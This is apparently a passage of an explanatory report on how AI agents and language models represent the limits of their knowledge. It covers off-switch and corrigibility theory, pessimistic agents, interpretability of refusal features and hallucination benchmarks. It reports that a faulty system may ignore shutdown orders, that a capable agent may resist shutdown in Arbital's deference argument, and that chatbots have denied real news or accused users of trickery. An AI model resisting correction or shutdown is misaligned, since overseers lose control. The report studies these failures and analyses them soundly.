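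Infra-Bayesian agents can partly avoid the problem by using raw observations. A camera with a fixed number of pixels has a finite, complete list of possible pictures, which includes pictures of a die in two halves. A hypothesis can leave the probabilities of those pictures unconstrained even if nobody imagined a broken die. But the theorems assume that the agent knows the loss for every history of actions and observations, so the designer must still assign losses to histories containing those pictures in advance.

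## Asking and deferring when the model may be wrong

An agent that cannot put a value on an outcome nobody foresaw can still ask a person what to do, or let that person stop it. It is less likely to do either when it is confident in its own judgement, because it then expects to gain less from the person's.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that is considering an action. The robot's goal is to do what is best for a particular person, but it is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, bypassing its off switch; switch itself off, which has a value of 0; or announce the action and wait while the person decides whether to press the switch.

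Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +40 to the person with probability 0.6 and −60 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 60 = 0. If the person knows the true value, she will allow the action in the first case and press the switch in the second, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 40 = 24. The table shows how the advantage of waiting shrinks as the robot becomes surer that the action is good.

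| Probability of +40 | Act at once | Wait for a person who is always right | Wait for a person who is wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 24 | 21.6 |
| 90% | 30 | 36 | 33.9 |
| 99% | 39 | 39.6 | 37.6 |
| 100% | 40 | 40 | 38 |

If the person is always right, waiting is never the worse choice, but its advantage falls to zero as the robot becomes certain. If she is wrong 5% of the time, the robot does better to act without her once it is more than about 97% sure that the action is good. Acting without the person can be reasonable, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car that should not offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, with a fallible person, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. It also warns against building such systems on machine-learning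 models that ignore uncertainty.

### When certainty arrives without the truth

The robot is uncertain only between the values it has considered. Suppose both are wrong, and the action will do harm worth −500 through something the robot's model has no variable for. Bayes' rule will still make the robot nearly certain of one of the two. If each observation favours +40 by only 3 to 2, twenty of them raise its probability from 60% to 99.98%, and the robot stops waiting. If the person then protests, the robot attributes this to her 5% error rate and remains 99.6% sure. She would have to protest three times, with independent errors, before it deferred. The robot stops deferring because it has nearly ruled out the other value it considered, even though it hasn't learned what she wants.

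Carey (2017) shows in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that a programming error can have the same effect. A system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. One system in ten has a sign error and calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ. This is more than 1 for either value of θ, so the faulty system takes the risky action whatever the person orders. In 5% of cases the system is faulty and θ is 1, and the result is a loss of 50. These cases lower the average result by 2.5, and no other case is worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever the person does.

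A shutdown command doesn't help if the system uses the same faulty formula to decide whether to obey it. If separate code forces the system to shut down on command, the person can order the safe action and shut down any system that disobeys, for an average of 0.9. But a faulty system will avoid the situation where the command works if it can. Carey also considers compensating the system for the reward it loses by shutting down, but in the version he tests, even a trivial benefit from avoiding the button brings the problem back. He recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the system is badly wrong.

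### Checking the model against a person's orders

A robot can sometimes detect from a person's orders that its model of her preferences is incomplete. Suppose the robot knows only the prices of three cafés, which are 2, 3 and 4. The person likes the garden at the café priced at 3, so she tells the robot to book that one. If she simply preferred lower prices she would choose the first café, and if she preferred higher prices she would choose the third, so neither preference explains her order.

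Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, turn this into a test. Their robot infers how much the person cares about each feature of an action, and then takes the action that scores best. With the right features, it can do better than blind obedience, because it corrects her occasional mistakes. If features are missing, it obeys less than it should and may do worse than a robot that simply follows orders. The test works as follows:

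1. Obey every order for a fixed number of rounds.
2. For each of these orders, find the preferences that best explain that order alone.
3. Check whether the robot would have chosen the same action under those preferences.
4. If it often would not, conclude that features are missing and obey from then on. Otherwise, start acting on the inferred preferences.

In simulations with ten trial rounds, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and equally well when none were missing. The test meets the three requirements set out at the start of this report: its result represents a missing feature without naming it, depends on evidence, and changes what the robot does.

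However, the test relies on the robot's own categories. Carey describes a robot that records a good action and a bad one as the same action. The person always orders the good one, so the robot predicts her orders perfectly and passes the test. It then repeatedly performs the bad one. If the good action was shutting down, the robot will permanently ignore that order.

### Fully updated deference

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article from a reference website on AI alignment, argues that uncertainty about human values won't keep a capable agent deferential. In its example, an agent considers three possible utility functions. When its programmers approach the off switch, it rules out the one it has been pursuing and gives the other two even odds. Suppose a compromise between them would score 40 under either, while people left to themselves would score 60 under the right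 one. Shutting down is then better than compromising. But if the agent could avoid shutdown, find out which function is right and then score 100, it would prefer to do that. The argument has four premises:

1. The agent treats people's behaviour as evidence about which utility function is right.
2. It can collect this evidence while avoiding shutdown.
3. Once it has learned the answer, it expects to do better than people would.
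4. It can foresee all this before it has learned anything.

Dropping the first premise doesn't make the agent defer, because if people's behaviour had no connection with the right utility function, the agent would have no reason to let them take over. The second premise could fail if people refused to cooperate with an agent that had disabled its switch. The third fails for a weak agent, which would accept shutdown if it expected to score only 50 after learning.

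If all four premises hold, the outcome depends on whether the agent's list contains the right function. If it does, and the evidence is good enough to identify that function, the agent is correct that people would be worse off without the agent. Arbital accepts that a reliable way to arrive at the right function would largely solve the alignment problem. If the right function is missing, the agent settles on a wrong one and resists shutdown as if its designers had given it that goal from the start. The argument is therefore mainly an objection to relying on uncertainty among listed values to protect against an incomplete list.

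Arbital suggests that the agent would need to believe its own reasoning leads to the wrong answer, even after it takes into account that people want to stop it. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* describes this as a possible wrongness that "isn't just one more kind of uncertainty to be summed over". The page gives no working formula for this. A catch-all hypothesis with a fixed likelihood would not be enough, because the agent could update on it like any other hypothesis.

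### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that combines worst-case planning with asking for help. The agent ranks its world models by posterior probability and takes them from the top until their total probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 95%. It scores each plan by the lowest expected reward under any of these models, then picks the plan with the highest score.

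The agent also has a mentor, who may be a person or a trusted program. At each step, the agent randomly draws one world model and one model of the mentor, according to their posterior probabilities, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. The agent lets the mentor choose the action if this value exceeds that of its own plan by more than a random margin, or if its own plan has a value of zero.

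Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that its probability of asking falls to zero. Their safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened, provided that the agent's models can compute whether it has. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time by its own choice is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c × w),

where w is the prior probability of the true world model and c is a constant that depends on E.

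Suppose E is staking all one's money on a single roll of a die. The agent's models include a twin of the true model that makes the same predictions until the first such stake, then predicts zero reward forever. Until the agent makes such a stake, no observation can distinguish the two, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at its starting value, c. As long as the agent keeps the twin among its plausible models, staking everything has a worst case of zero, so the agent chooses something else or asks, even if nobody has told it that such stakes are dangerous.

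The proof requires the true environment to be in the class. It relies on the true model's posterior probability being unlikely to fall far below its prior, w, so the bound is meaningless if w is zero. Even when w is positive, the agent may have to be extremely pessimistic. For example, if w is 0.001 and c is 0.01, a 99% guarantee requires β to be at least 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter consider the assumption harmless if the class contains every world model that is computable in a broad sense, but they acknowledge that such an agent would be intractable.

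Part of the safety argument holds even if every model is false, at least for a finite class. The ratio between the posterior weights of a false model and its twin also stays the same until E happens. Suppose there are 1,000 models, each with a twin that starts with a hundredth of the model's weight. At any time before then, at least one of these 2,000 has a posterior of 1/2,000 or more, so some twin has at least 1/200,000. If β is above 0.999995, the agent always keeps a twin that predicts a bad outcome if E happens.

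The other two guarantees do depend on the class containing the true model. If it doesn't, the agent may never match the mentor, and it may keep asking forever or stop too early. The protection also covers only events for which the class contains twins. If no model in the class can detect a split die, none predicts a bad outcome from betting on one.

### Bounds on the probability of harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use a similar idea to check another agent's actions. They compare the theories in a Bayesian system to a committee in which one unknown member is right, so an action is safe enough if even the member who expects the most harm considers it safe enough.

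The check drops very implausible theories so that they can't block everything. It ranks theories by posterior probability and keeps one only if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is always among those kept. In that case, the highest probability of harm under any kept theory is an upper limit on the true probability of harm.

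This proof also needs the true theory to have a prior above zero. If the true theory is missing, the theories that best predict the observations may all be wrong about a harm that hasn't happened yet, and even the highest estimate of harm among them may be too low. Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem how to remove the need for a single model that is right about everything.

The check was tested on a simulated ten-armed gambling machine that exploded if a reward was too high. The true theory was always one of 1,024 equally probable ones, so a 95% guarantee required α to be below about 0.00005. With α near zero, the check rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. Explosions were frequent when α was near one and the check rejected few actions.

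Later work on the same programme addresses some of the gaps. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that the system's estimates become undefined when a question assumes something with practically zero probability, and proposes rejecting such questions. The system would then reject a question that assumes a throw of thirteen with two dice, but it would not detect the hidden magnet, because each roll the magnet affects still looks possible.

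Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, require that the model class contain at least one correct causal model. They justify this by saying that the language for describing models is general enough to include mathematics and code of any length. Their safety theorem bounds the chance that training produces a predictor that systematically understates harm, but it measures harm by the ideal Bayesian posterior, not the real world. They leave open whether that posterior accounts for the relevant hazards. The theorem therefore addresses hidden goals in the predictor, but a hazard that the posterior misses could still go undetected.

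### A reason to keep asking

A representation of incompleteness could give an agent a reason to ask even when its posterior is sharp. Suppose the robot that is practically certain of +40 reserves 2% for the possibility that its model omits something important, in which case it expects the action to be worth −200. With a person who is wrong 5% of the time, its choices are now worth:

- acting at once: 0.98 × 40 − 0.02 × 200 = 35.2
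- waiting: 0.95 × 0.98 × 40 − 0.05 × 0.02 × 200 = 37.0

The reserve makes the robot wait, since acting would otherwise be worth 40 and waiting 38. An unexpected veto should increase the reserve, but further evidence that favours +40 over −60 should not shrink it, because that evidence doesn't show that these are the only possibilities. Someone still has to supply the 2% and the −200, and asking helps only if the person knows about whatever the model lacks.

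A robot whose reserve never shrinks will never stop asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an agent with too little confidence in its own judgement will be ineffective. To avoid this, the robot could base the reserve on how often the person has vetoed actions it expected her to approve. In this example, waiting is worthwhile only if the reserve is above about 1%. If the robot estimated the chance of an unexpected veto with Laplace's rule, it would stop asking after about 95 approvals in a row. It would then get no more answers that could reveal a change, so it should still occasionally ask at random. It should also start a new count for unfamiliar kinds of action.

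Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study how rarely an agent without a Bayesian prior can ask for help. They require the total risk of catastrophe to stay low, not just the average risk per decision, because a 0.1% risk per decision leaves only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 decisions without a catastrophe. They prove that, in general, an agent that does not ask constantly is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if its mentor could always avoid one.

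They also give conditions under which the share of decisions where the agent must ask can fall to zero, while the agent becomes almost as safe as its mentor. The mentor's advice for one situation must be nearly as good in similar situations, and the mentor must follow a fixed policy from a known class that is simple enough to learn. The agent's hypotheses must therefore include the mentor's true policy, but not necessarily the true world. A mentor breaks this assumption if she notices that someone has swapped the die and changes her advice although the agent's input looks the same.

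People also have limited time to answer. *The Oversight Game* (2025) models when an agent should ask and when a person should oversee it, without relying on the agent's uncertainty about the person's preferences. Other proposals build deference into the agent's goals so that it still defers when it has no doubt. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the agent separate utilities for safety, and *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) modifies any given goal so that the agent accepts updates to it. Such an agent could obey a shutdown command while certain of a false model, but people would have to notice the mistake without any warning from the agent.

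## Whether large language models represent the limits of their knowledge

Large language models could in principle give that warning themselves, because they can write "I may be missing something". But the sentence alone is weak evidence that a model represents the limits of its knowledge. Human writing is full of such remarks, and developers train models to make them, so a model could produce one as mechanically as the die agent that prints "my model may be incomplete" under every forecast. An internal state that differs between questions the model can answer and questions it can't would be better evidence. Even that state is useful only if it changes behaviour, for example by making the model decline, ask or search. Experiments have sometimes found the statement, the internal state or the change in behaviour without the other two.

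### Features for known and unknown names

A language model turns each word or piece of a word into a long list of numbers, which successive layers update. To analyse these lists, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each list as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Researchers call these patterns features, and many correspond to something a person can name.

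In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for features that track whether a model knows about something. They asked Google's open Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Some features in the middle layers were active almost only for one group or the other, and the best of them did so for all four types of entity. One feature for unknown entities was active for "Wilson Brown", not a real player, for the film "20 Angry Men" and for the misspelt "Michael Joordan". Features for unknown entities were also more active for 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

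To find out whether the features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues changed them by hand while asking a chat version of the model 100 questions about unknown entities. Turning up the unknown-entity feature raised refusals to nearly 100%. Removing it from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. They could also make the model refuse a question about a famous basketball player, or make up facts about Wilson Brown after it had first declined to answer. The unknown-entity feature works partly by reducing the attention that later layers give to the name, where they would otherwise find the facts.

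The dictionary of features came from the base model, before any chat training. Developers trained the chat model to decline some questions, and this training seems to have used a signal that was already in the base model.

The model's explicit statements were less reliable than the signal. When Ferrando and colleagues asked "Are you sure you know" a given player or film, the model leaned towards "yes" even for entities it knew nothing about. Strengthening the known-entity feature shifted this answer only slightly. The researchers also caution that a model with this kind of self-knowledge does not necessarily have any other kind.

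### A refusal that familiar names switch off

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. A group of "can't answer" features appears to be active by default when a user asks something, and features for known people and known answers suppress them. The model answered "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked about Michael Batkin, it apologized that it had no record of him, because nothing about that name suppressed the "can't answer" features.

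Interventions mostly confirmed this account. When the researchers turned up the known-answer features for Batkin, the model named apparently random sports, including chess. Turning the same features down for Jordan sometimes made the model reply with words such as "Hypothetical". But turning up the features for unknown names alone did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and the interventions had to be very strong to have interesting effects. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. They say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published cases are the successes.

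A default like this avoids the food inspector's problem with her catch-all. Nobody has to specify how probable the evidence would be under an unknown hypothesis, because the doubt is there from the start and only something familiar removes it. For unfamiliar names, the mechanism meets all three requirements set out at the start: the features represent missing knowledge without identifying what is missing, they respond to the question, and they change the answer.

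However, the model's default of declining to answer can switch off for the wrong reason. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named a famous paper that he did not write. His name had weakly activated the known-entity features, although the model had no reliable memory of his papers. When the researchers turned those features down far enough, the model declined to answer. Asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who worked on the study, it declined without any intervention. Dietterich's familiarity hypothesis predicts a similar fault in image classifiers, which would accept an elephant with wings as familiar.

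An experiment on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes its interpretability research, found that asking a model to play a child made its "I don't know" features more active, even for a question it could normally answer. These features therefore partly reflect which character the model is playing. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a model can judge whether it knows a name without examining its own activity, because a separate circuit that has learned which names are familiar is enough. This hardly matters to a user who wants fewer invented facts, but such a circuit would not help a model notice faults in its own reasoning.

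### When the signal is too weak to stop an answer

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied why models answer questions that their own internal activity marks as unanswerable. They tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three kinds of question: some with no definite answer, some about a passage that doesn't contain the answer, and some that need a document the researchers had removed. Just before the model's first word, they calculated

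Δ = highest logit of any word that starts an answer − highest logit of any word that starts a refusal

where a refusal starts with something like "I don't know". The model tends to answer if Δ is positive and to decline if it is negative, and the sign matched what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases.

The margin Δ was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, and it distinguished the two with an average AUROC of 0.81. But it often didn't fall below zero for unanswerable questions, so the models still answered 27% of them (11% to 41%, depending on the model). They also wrongly declined 32% of the answerable questions, so being too eager to answer doesn't fully explain their errors.

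Nguyen and colleagues then located the components that affect the margin most, typically about 5% of those in each model. The components that push the model towards answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that push it towards declining act later and are often too weak to reverse the earlier effect. Amplifying the later group cut wrong answers to unanswerable questions by about a third but also made the models decline more questions they could have answered.

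A better approach was to train a small separate network to read these components and decide whether the model should answer. This raised the share of correct decisions by 12.2 percentage points, to 81%, and cut wrongly declined questions from 32% to 13%. The small network needed labelled examples of both kinds of question, much as detectors of unfamiliar images do better with examples of unfamiliar images. But it also helped on two collections of questions it had not trained on, by an average of about seven points.

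An internal difference between answerable and unanswerable questions might reflect their wording. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, reduced this risk by using pairs of questions that differ only in one place, such as "Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*?" and the same question about *Starlight Reverie*, which doesn't exist. They averaged the model's internal activity over 64 questions of each type and subtracted one average from the other:

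direction = average activity when the model should decline − average activity when it should answer

They did the same for ambiguous questions and for harmful requests. Adding any of the three directions to the activity of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, could make it decline more often, and subtracting them made it decline less often. Random directions had no such effect. Each direction also affected responses to the other two kinds of prompt, so the three share a common part. Some of what looks like a representation of ignorance may therefore be a general tendency to decline, which is also active for harmful requests.

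These experiments used small models, partly because researchers need access to a model's internal activity. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports the same mismatch between signal and behaviour in models that write out long chains of reasoning, which often fail to decline unsolvable problems even though their internal activity indicates whether a problem is solvable.

### How often current models guess

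The largest models allow fewer internal experiments, but anyone can ask them questions and count the wrong answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a test by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The original version has 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics, including law, medicine and software. One example, which *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reprints, asks in what year the philosopher Paul Redding introduced a particular phrase. The model can't search, and its instructions state that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. The test's hallucination rate is

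wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions declined)

It is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model didn't get fully right. A model that always guesses has a rate near 100%, and one that declines whenever it doesn't know has a rate of zero.

| Company | Earlier models | Models from autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol: 92% | GPT-6 Astra: 51%; GPT-6.2 Astra: 59%; GPT-6.2 Sol: 55% |
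| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 48% | Claude Opus 5.5: 50% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro: 88%; Gemini 3.1 Pro: 50% | Gemini 4 Argon: 4%; Gemini 4 Carbon: 11% |

The figures for GPT-6.2 come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and those for Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). For the earlier OpenAI models, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported the fall from 92% to 51% and noted that accuracy did not fall with it. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning* gives the rates for Gemini 3 Pro and Sonnet 4.5, and The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the next version's rate was 38 points lower. Comparisons over time are approximate because the current version of the test has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000.

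Google's progress shows that leading models don't have to guess most of the time when they don't know the answer. A model that knows more doesn't necessarily guess less. GPT-6.2 Astra gets more of these questions right than any model except Claude Fable 5.2, but it gives a wrong answer to more than half of the rest.

A low hallucination rate doesn't by itself show that a model can tell what it knows from what it doesn't. In the original results, GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered 16% correctly and had a rate of 26%. Per 1,000 questions, GPT-5 gave about 390 right answers and 494 wrong ones, and Haiku gave about 160 right and 218 wrong. Leaving aside partly right answers, 56% of GPT-5's answers were wrong, as were 58% of Haiku's. Haiku guessed much less often, but the answers it gave were no more reliable.

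Gemini 4 Carbon's low hallucination rate is more impressive because Carbon also had the best overall score on the test when it came out. That score also counts accuracy, so a model could not reach the top just by declining to answer nearly every question.

Questions can also be unanswerable for everyone. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 collections of questions, which included unsolved problems, missing details, false premises and outdated information. Larger models were hardly better at declining to answer. Models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning were worse, by 24% on average, even on mathematics and science, the subjects this training focuses on. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and Google's rates have fallen since then, so the result may no longer hold everywhere.

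### A scoring rule that makes guessing a mistake

Kalai and colleagues related hallucination to the share of facts seen only once in training. They also argue that it persists because of how most tests are graded. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a model that guesses will on average outscore an equally knowledgeable model that answers "I don't know". Developers who want high scores will therefore train their models to guess.

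Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses k points and declining to answer scores 0. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering scores p − k(1 − p) on average. This is positive only if p is greater than k/(1 + k).

The table applies this rule to a test of 1,000 questions. The model answers 400 correctly without guessing, and 10% of its guesses on the other 600 are right, so guessing adds 60 right answers and 540 wrong ones.

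| Cost of a wrong answer | Score if it guesses | Score if it declines | Answering pays if confidence is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 460 | 400 | 0% |
| 1 | −80 | 400 | 50% |
| 9 | −4,400 | 400 | 90% |

Jackson and colleagues use a penalty of 1 for wrong answers in their main index. Only three of the 36 models they tested scored above zero, so a program that declined every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth.

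Kalai and colleagues think that adding more tests of hallucination will achieve little while the most influential tests still reward guessing, so they want the developers of those tests to change their scoring. Artificial Analysis has partly done this. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, 10% of its overall ranking depends on accuracy on this test and 5% on avoiding hallucination. The model in the table would get 4.6 of these 15 points if it guessed and 9 if it declined. Companies rarely disclose enough about their training to show whether this change caused the recent falls in guessing.

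A penalty for wrong answers can only make a model act on doubts it already has. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 9, and declining scores 0, so the model should answer only if its chance of being right is above 90%. The model is 95% confident in its answer, assuming that the question makes sense, but there is a 10% chance that the question rests on a mistake and every direct answer is wrong. The true chance of being right is therefore 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5%, and the model should decline. If it ignores the possibility of a mistake, it will expect to gain half a point by answering, when it will actually lose 0.45 points on average. Training with this penalty on many such questions could teach the model to be more cautious, but only about the kinds of mistake that the training questions contain.

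### News from after the training cutoff

Every language model has a training cutoff, the date at which its training text ends. People use the model for months or years afterwards, while governments fall and companies release new products. A model can learn from its training text that all this happens, so it can know that the world has changed in ways it cannot list. This is an everyday form of awareness of unawareness, and it is almost certain to be relevant, unlike the possibility that physics is wrong.

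In January 2026 the United States captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Within hours, the magazine Wired asked several chatbots about it, and ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen," according to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web So Why Don't They*. Wired's article, *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*, called this expected behaviour, because the training data for that version of ChatGPT ended in September 2024.

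The cutoff explains why the model had no record of the event, but denying the event meant treating the training data as a complete list of everything that has ever happened. This is the same closed-world assumption as in the railway timetable example, applied here to data that was 15 months out of date. Columbia Journalism Review also questions whether the cutoff is the real limit, since chatbots can search the web.

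Claude Sonnet 4.5 lacked the same information but handled the question better. According to *AI Chatbots and Real-Time News* (2026), a blog post about the test, it first replied that it had no information about an invasion and that "This hasn't happened as of my knowledge cutoff in January 2025". It then searched the web and summarized the morning's news. The answer, the reason for doubt and the action all fitted together. (The blogger seems to have been less sure, since the post describes the events "as they would have been reported if real".)

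Access to evidence doesn't help if the model rejects it. Karpathy tested Google's Gemini 3 in November 2025, a day before its release. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* reports that the model claimed it was still 2024 and accused him of trying to trick it. It kept giving the year as 2024 after he showed it news articles, images and screenshots of search results.

Suspicion of a user can be reasonable, because people do try to trick chatbots. Suppose such articles are 100 times as probable if the year is 2025 as if it is 2024, when they would have to be forged. A model that starts with odds of 10,000 to one against 2025 should still put the chance of 2025 at only about 1%. If it started with odds of nine to one in favour, the same articles would raise that chance to 99.9%. The error is in starting with such long odds against 2025. Gemini 3 came out ten months after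 its stated cutoff of January 2025, and the version of ChatGPT that Wired tested was in use 15 months after its own. A model that can't check the date should therefore assume that a year or more has probably passed since its cutoff.

The model can make this correction without learning anything about what happened in the meantime. De Canson similarly argues that someone can have good reasons to believe a catch-all hypothesis without knowing what it contains. There are many past models from which to estimate the delay, but fewer cases from which to estimate the failure of a fundamental theory.

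A model that accepts any claim about events after its training cutoff makes the opposite error, because a user can falsely persuade it that a president has resigned or a medicine has been withdrawn. The model should check such claims if it can search, and otherwise say that they might be true but that it has no way to tell.

The interpretability results suggest why models may have difficulty with this, although none of the experiments tested this case. A song released after the cutoff usually has an unfamiliar title, which can activate the features for unknown entities. But the question about Venezuela contained only familiar names. If ChatGPT has a mechanism like the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, those names would tend to suppress its uncertainty, as Karpathy's name did.

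Searching doesn't fully solve the problem either. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes an audit of six commercial chatbots on emerging news. Their accuracy differed substantially between regions of the world and dropped sharply when the prompts were imperfect.

### When the framework is wrong

Most tests of whether models know their limits concern missing facts that the models already have the concepts to understand. A model that lacks the news about Venezuela still has the concepts it involves, including presidents, soldiers and arrests. Someone's unknown birthday is an even smaller gap, because the answer is one of 366 dates. A question with a false premise involves a slightly larger gap. Anyone who asks who wrote *Starlight Reverie* assumes that the novel exists, so a good reply has to reject that assumption instead of naming an author, though this still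 requires only ordinary ideas about books.

Models have become very good at learning unfamiliar rules. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9%. This is strong evidence that language models can do more than apply rules from their training data. But players of these games know from the start that they are missing the rules. The die agent had no such hint about the magnet, and it already had a rule that seemed to work.

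In experiments closer to the agent's situation, Singh and colleagues silently changed the computers that agents were working on. Those agents mostly had the concepts they needed but worked from assumptions that no longer held. GPT-6 Astra is newer than those agents and may do better. A high score on games with openly missing rules is some reason to expect this, but it doesn't measure how readily a model gives up an assumption that nobody has questioned.

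Someone could test this by giving a language model the record of 1,000 rolls of the die with the magnet and asking it to forecast the next roll. Every word in the request would be familiar, so a mechanism that responds to unfamiliar names would probably not produce doubt. The model would have to examine the order of the rolls. Asking whether anything was odd about the record would give away part of the answer. A fair test would mix altered records with ordinary ones and count false alarms as well as detections, as in the evaluation of the Monopoly agents.

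Even then, the model would have the concept of a magnet. A harder test would use a model whose training text ended in 1914 and give it the measurements of Mercury's orbit. The model might propose an unseen planet near the sun, as some nineteenth-century astronomers did, which would add an object but leave Newton's theory unchanged. Or it might reply that several such repairs had failed and that the theory itself could be wrong in a way the model couldn't describe. The second reply would represent a fault in the theory itself, unless the model gave it just as readily about orbits that the theory predicts correctly.
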